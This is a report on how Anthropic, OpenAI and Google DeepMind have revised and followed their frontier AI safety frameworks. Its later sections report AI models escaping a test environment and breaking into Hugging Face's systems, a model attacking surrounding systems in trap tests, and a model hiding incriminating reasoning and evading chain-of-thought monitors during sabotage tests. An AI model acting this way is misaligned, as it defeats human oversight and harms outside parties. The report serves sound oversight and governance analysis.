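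This is a serious problem whenever a company judges its own models. But Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure by giving the decision to someone without a stake in the answer. Version 3.0 moves a little in that direction by using outside reviews, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final judgment.

The old policy also seemed to require security that Anthropic could not build in time. RAND considers the highest level on its security scale "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made its definitions of ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

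Karnofsky concluded from the company's experience that its goals should be ambitious but achievable. Making filters hard to bypass was difficult but possible, and the policy got many departments to work on it together. ASL-4 was so far beyond what staff could achieve that they could either gamble on unlikely solutions or make small improvements and hope for more time. The filters are good evidence for his view, but Anthropic built them under a rule that could block a launch. The Roadmap has no such rule, and Karnofsky relies on embarrassment and poor performance reviews instead.

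He also explained why Anthropic had not waited to use its escape clause. He said that waiting would have required staff to follow two incompatible plans, and that a last-minute change would have taught other companies to drop their promises as soon as they became inconvenient. He did not expect invoking the clause to alarm anyone, because the evidence of danger was still ambiguous.

### What outsiders made of it

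Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, initially viewed version 3.0 negatively but came to see it more positively. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the greater transparency but worried that danger could now rise gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm.

Anthropic still publishes thresholds and must discuss in its Risk Reports whether a model has crossed them, so an attentive reader could still notice a crossing. But a crossing no longer stops anything by itself. Each report could describe slightly more risk than the last, and each time the chief executive could decide that the benefits justify the risk.

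Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, and other critics objected that people had relied on the old promise. Some said it had influenced their decisions about where to work. One critic reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had publicly defended such policies in 2023 as a way to pause under specified conditions. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, but said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what and who had acted on it.

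The escape clause only partly answers this complaint. Anyone who read it knew that a reckless rival could release Anthropic from its promise to wait. But Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". It changed the rule before it needed the exception, so it never had to declare publicly that the exception applied. People who had relied on the clause as written could reasonably have expected that declaration before the rule changed.

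Anthropic had also always reserved the right to revise the policy. Critics replied that a promise its maker can change at any time is not a commitment. Karnofsky pointed out that this revision took a year of work, but the slow pace does not show that outsiders had any power to prevent it.

Another group of critics accepted that Anthropic could not safely pause alone but thought it should be much more vocal about this. They argued that a company that believes competition is forcing it to drop safety commitments should campaign for governments to stop the competition, instead of treating political indifference as unchangeable. They also noted that Karnofsky stands to gain financially, through his marriage, from Anthropic's success. Karnofsky agreed that society cannot leave the matter to companies, and saw the industry recommendations and outside reviews as steps towards regulation.

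In February, Karnofsky doubted that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, but later events have partly contradicted him. OpenAI's training pause in August was the first exception. The company paused again in September after an AI agent escaped a test environment. OpenAI said this second pause came "at a real competitive cost", in a statement quoted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic paused releases in November. These pauses were limited, and a safety framework was at most one of the causes, but they show that leading companies will sometimes accept a delay without waiting for their rivals.

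### OpenAI's rewrites

OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, its first revision since 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It cut four risk levels to two by dropping Low and Medium. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk and moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked categories to a list for further research. That list also covers the risk that models deliberately do badly on tests or copy themselves without permission.

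OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says these changes focus the framework more sharply on severe dangers and tie each remaining level to a specific duty. OpenAI also wanted more automated testing because it could now improve models often, sometimes without a major new training run. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

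In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz rejected OpenAI's reasoning on persuasion. The first framework's Critical level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, which is hard to call a minor danger. He conceded that the Low and Medium levels had little practical effect, since OpenAI could release models at either level. But he valued the full scale because it helped people compare models and think about how close each was to serious danger. Specialists can still follow that progress through the test results OpenAI publishes with its major releases, but other readers have lost a simple warning that a model is approaching High.

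OpenAI has since included risk tiers for "harmful manipulation" in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. This weakens the case that persuasion, a related danger, was unsuitable for risk levels, although OpenAI may define manipulation more narrowly.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on his site AI Lab Watch, found the High threshold for cybersecurity vague. He worried about its emphasis on automation, because a model could greatly strengthen human hackers before it automated their work. He also found it unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse had to provide, and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its safeguards for Critical models. The framework partly addresses this last problem by requiring development to stop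 until OpenAI specifies those safeguards, but the company would then be writing the standard while one of its own models was on hold.

OpenAI's new escape clause was narrower than the one in Anthropic's policy at the time. OpenAI can use it only after a rival's release, whereas Anthropic could have used its own when a rival was close to a threshold. Still, both companies' promises depended partly on what the least careful frontier developer did.

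In August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise the framework again with help from outside organisations, but it appears not to have published the new version by early December. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses the tracked categories and the High and Critical levels from 2025. A day later, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release. This document covers some of the topics OpenAI had promised to add to the framework, but does not replace it.

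On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits that all leading companies would share. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Companies can calculate perplexity far more exactly than "meaningful" help to a novice, but it does not directly measure whether a model can help build a weapon. Constantin points out that the proposal also doesn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. Both companies say they are cautious about acting alone partly because they fear falling behind. Shared limits would address that fear, but only if someone could check that rivals were obeying them.

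### Clarifying, loosening and adding

Google DeepMind's revisions have mostly added to its framework. In 2025 it matched each capability threshold with a recommended level of security, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models. In April 2026 it added a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels.

The other two companies' changes are more mixed:

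| Revision | Clarified | Loosened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | ASL means a set of safeguards, no longer also a class of models | Tests fixed in advance; testing every three months; narrow escape clause | AI research threshold; reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | AI research threshold split into two levels | Promise to define the next level's tests early; some protection against insiders | Threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
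| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | Company plans separated from advice to the industry | Implied promise to pause; ASL-4 and above; state-level security without help | Risk Reports; Roadmap; industry recommendations |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.3 (April and May 2026) | Meaning of "two years" of progress; freedom to pause | Higher biology threshold, in the ability it requires | Trust's powers over outside review; smaller disasters under the biology threshold |
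| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | Criteria for tracking a danger; duties at each level | Persuasion and nuclear tracking; safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system | Safeguards Reports; research categories |

In rewriting its policy, Anthropic cut back most on what it must do after a worrying result and added most to what it must disclose. Disclosure can still restrain a company if employees, customers or governments act on what they learn, but under the old policy Anthropic had promised to stop without waiting for them to act.

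## Have the companies done what their frameworks say?

Anthropic has admitted to several small breaches of its framework. Most other accusations against the three companies are still disputed, either because the company changed the rule before it applied or because people read the wording differently.

### The lapses Anthropic reported

In October 2024, a year after its first policy took effect, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four shortfalls. It had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced a test of autonomous work without amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an amendment. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one field it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer.

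The weak testing matters more than the missed deadline. One of the missing techniques was best-of-N, in which testers let a model attempt a task several times and count its best attempt. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five will usually fail if tested once, but it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker can keep trying, so a test without repeated attempts can make a dangerous model look safe.

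Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models' capabilities, and judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It began tracking gaps in its testing. But its new policy also relaxed two of the rules it had failed to meet, the testing deadline and the buffer, which it lacked the techniques to establish reliably. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the lapses, because outsiders would have struggled to discover most of them, but this also means that nobody outside the company can tell whether the list was complete.

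### Promises changed before they fell due

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that ASL-3 models had to meet. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Under version 2.2 of the policy, it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders, or any insiders whom a state had compromised. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

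Anthropic called its revision of the security requirements minor. Critics called it a quiet weakening, and the timing supports their suspicion, since the company relaxed the standard just before it first had to meet it. Employees with access to a model's weights are also among the people more likely to steal them. Anthropic did not break its policy by releasing Opus 4 under the new wording, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would have complied with the old wording.

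On the day of the release, the journalist Garrison Lovely also criticized Anthropic in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), pointing out that it had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that Anthropic had since changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests for whether a model is approaching the next level, and that Anthropic had not published these.

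Anthropic had formally dropped that part of the promise in March 2025. It also had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, so even under the old wording it could have argued that the promise was not yet due. This is therefore better evidence that Anthropic drops commitments than that it breaks them. The spokesperson denied that the company could change its policy at will, pointing out that the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

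### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said in the system card that it did so as a precaution and lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. According to Fortune (2026), the protections included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced functions.

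The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards against misalignment, meaning unintended model behaviour such as deceiving developers or hiding abilities. OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it has both High cyber ability and "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. Its staff had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

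The disagreement is over one table in the 2025 framework. In the column explaining the danger, OpenAI wrote that a model could undermine the company's oversight "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. In the column listing the required safeguards, it called for protection against misalignment in any large-scale internal use of a model at High, with no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's interpretation fits the stated danger, but the Midas Project's is closer to the wording of the safeguard requirement.

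OpenAI also treated its doubts about the model inconsistently. It could not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it applied the cyber safeguards as a precaution. It had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy either, yet it relied on indirect tests to conclude that the model did not need the additional safeguards. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and tried to clarify it in the system card. The Midas Project argued that it should have done so before the release.

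The allegation has legal weight because of SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires major AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and it forbids misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of companies, which choose their own plans and may change them, but must not break them or lie about them.

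### Astra, the first model at Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, several outside experts argued that the models appeared to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that OpenAI should therefore have halted their development.

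OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it agreed. Johnston thought a plain reading of the threshold covered the incident, but that this could be disputed. One route to Critical requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and outsiders could not tell whether the flaws in this case were serious enough. OpenAI has since said that it rated Sol at High and that Astra, which was not involved in the breach, is the first model it has designated Critical. This implies that it does not rate the other model in the incident as Critical either.

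On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it extended monitoring to every use in which Astra could act through tools. It also informed the White House, and an official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said it did so voluntarily.

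On 18 August, OpenAI reported the two-week training pause, which covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run remained on hold, and many Astra projects were waiting for more secure systems. Smaller training runs and product work continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. The new monitoring alone used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power it monitored.

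OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced both that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, but at first limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

The framework of April 2025 gave OpenAI little guidance for this situation:

| Provision in the 2025 framework | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
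|---|---|
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Promised a revision on 18 August, but released Astra under the 2025 text |
| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | Paused some work and held back large runs, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| Sufficiently minimize the risk during development | Encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated its test environments and monitored its use of tools |
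| The Safety Advisory Group recommends and OpenAI's leadership decides | Leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for release after the group's recommendation |
| Publish test results and the reasons for release | Published a system card on the day of release |

OpenAI's update came later than the company had said it expected, though it had not firmly promised an earlier one. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI obeyed the rule to halt. It never stopped all development of Astra, but it announced the Critical finding only when it considered the safeguards ready, so it never publicly had a model at Critical without safeguards that it judged adequate.

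OpenAI restricted work on Astra while it was still unsure, as a cautious company should. But a less careful company could use the same sequence to avoid a halt, by delaying the finding until its safeguards were finished. A rule that applied as soon as a company could not rule out Critical would prevent this.

OpenAI's later account weakens the evidence that the threshold led to the training pause. In September, OpenAI described the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face breach and gave no dates for it. The restrictions of 7 August are better evidence that the framework had an effect, because OpenAI tied them directly to the possibility that Astra was Critical.

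### Was Astra at Critical, and were the safeguards enough?

The evidence for the Critical finding was strong but not entirely consistent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes trials in which experts gave the model a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke the protections of an operating system within 12 hours.

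Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited these failures to argue that Astra belonged at High, but it chose the stricter classification. That is evidence against the suspicion that companies always interpret their thresholds to suit themselves.

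The safeguards are harder to judge because the framework did not specify what a Critical model needed. OpenAI set requirements in September, but did not say how often a safeguard could fail. Its protections must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra against well-protected critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

Some of the results are encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol, and further filters back up the model's own refusals. Limiting access also has a large effect. On tests that ask for a working demonstration of an attack, Astra completes 2.4% of tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% in the version for vetted defenders. The protection therefore depends heavily on whom OpenAI approves and how well those users guard their accounts.

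OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. A week after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that passing such tests does not establish that the model will be reliable elsewhere.

The most worrying result concerns monitoring, which OpenAI does partly by reading Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI replied that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade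 monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break restrictions overall. Still, OpenAI was relying more on monitoring even though its new model was harder to monitor.

*OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, published by The Next Web in August, identified the underlying problem as the lack of an independent judge. OpenAI itself decided what the threshold meant, whether Astra had crossed it, which safeguards were necessary and whether they worked.

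### Google's late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published no safety report for several weeks. Lovely described the first report, published in April, as lacking detail. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking commitments it had made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where companies promised to be open about how they test their models. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

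The parliamentarians' complaint was about the Seoul pledge, not the Frontier Safety Framework, and a late report does not show that Google skipped any tests. But people were using the model while outsiders could not see how close Google thought it was to a Critical Capability Level. If the tests had found a problem, the public would have learned of it too late to object to the release.

### Who can check?

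The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause in advanced AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies on their safety practices. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts assessed public documents and companies' answers to a survey. The panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The index covers much more than compliance with frameworks, and its graders have no power to inspect companies' internal records, so they can more easily tell that a company lacks a policy than that it has broken one.

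METR has had closer access to the evidence. Before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about the conditions of its tests. METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that the results were not misleading. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the models had behaved. They wrote in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

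METR can study an incident in six days, but it can't audit a company in that time, and it can investigate only when a company lets it. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. METR said Anthropic had reported similar escapes by its own models, and it has documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. In August, however, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). An independent record of incidents would help outsiders test that claim.

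Employees see more than any outside reviewer. OpenAI's framework lets any employee report a suspected violation, and in 2026 Anthropic expanded its reporting channels and gave staff a way to ask informally whether something breaks the policy. These arrangements work only if employees trust them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this, and one, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, but the firings may still make other employees more careful about what they tell a reviewer.

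The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

California's attorney general can enforce SB 53 without a company's consent. But the law holds companies to the frameworks they choose to publish, which gives them a reason to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The company said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law required. OpenAI might therefore argue that some promises in the Preparedness Framework are not legally binding, and a court may have to decide whether SB 53 covers both documents.
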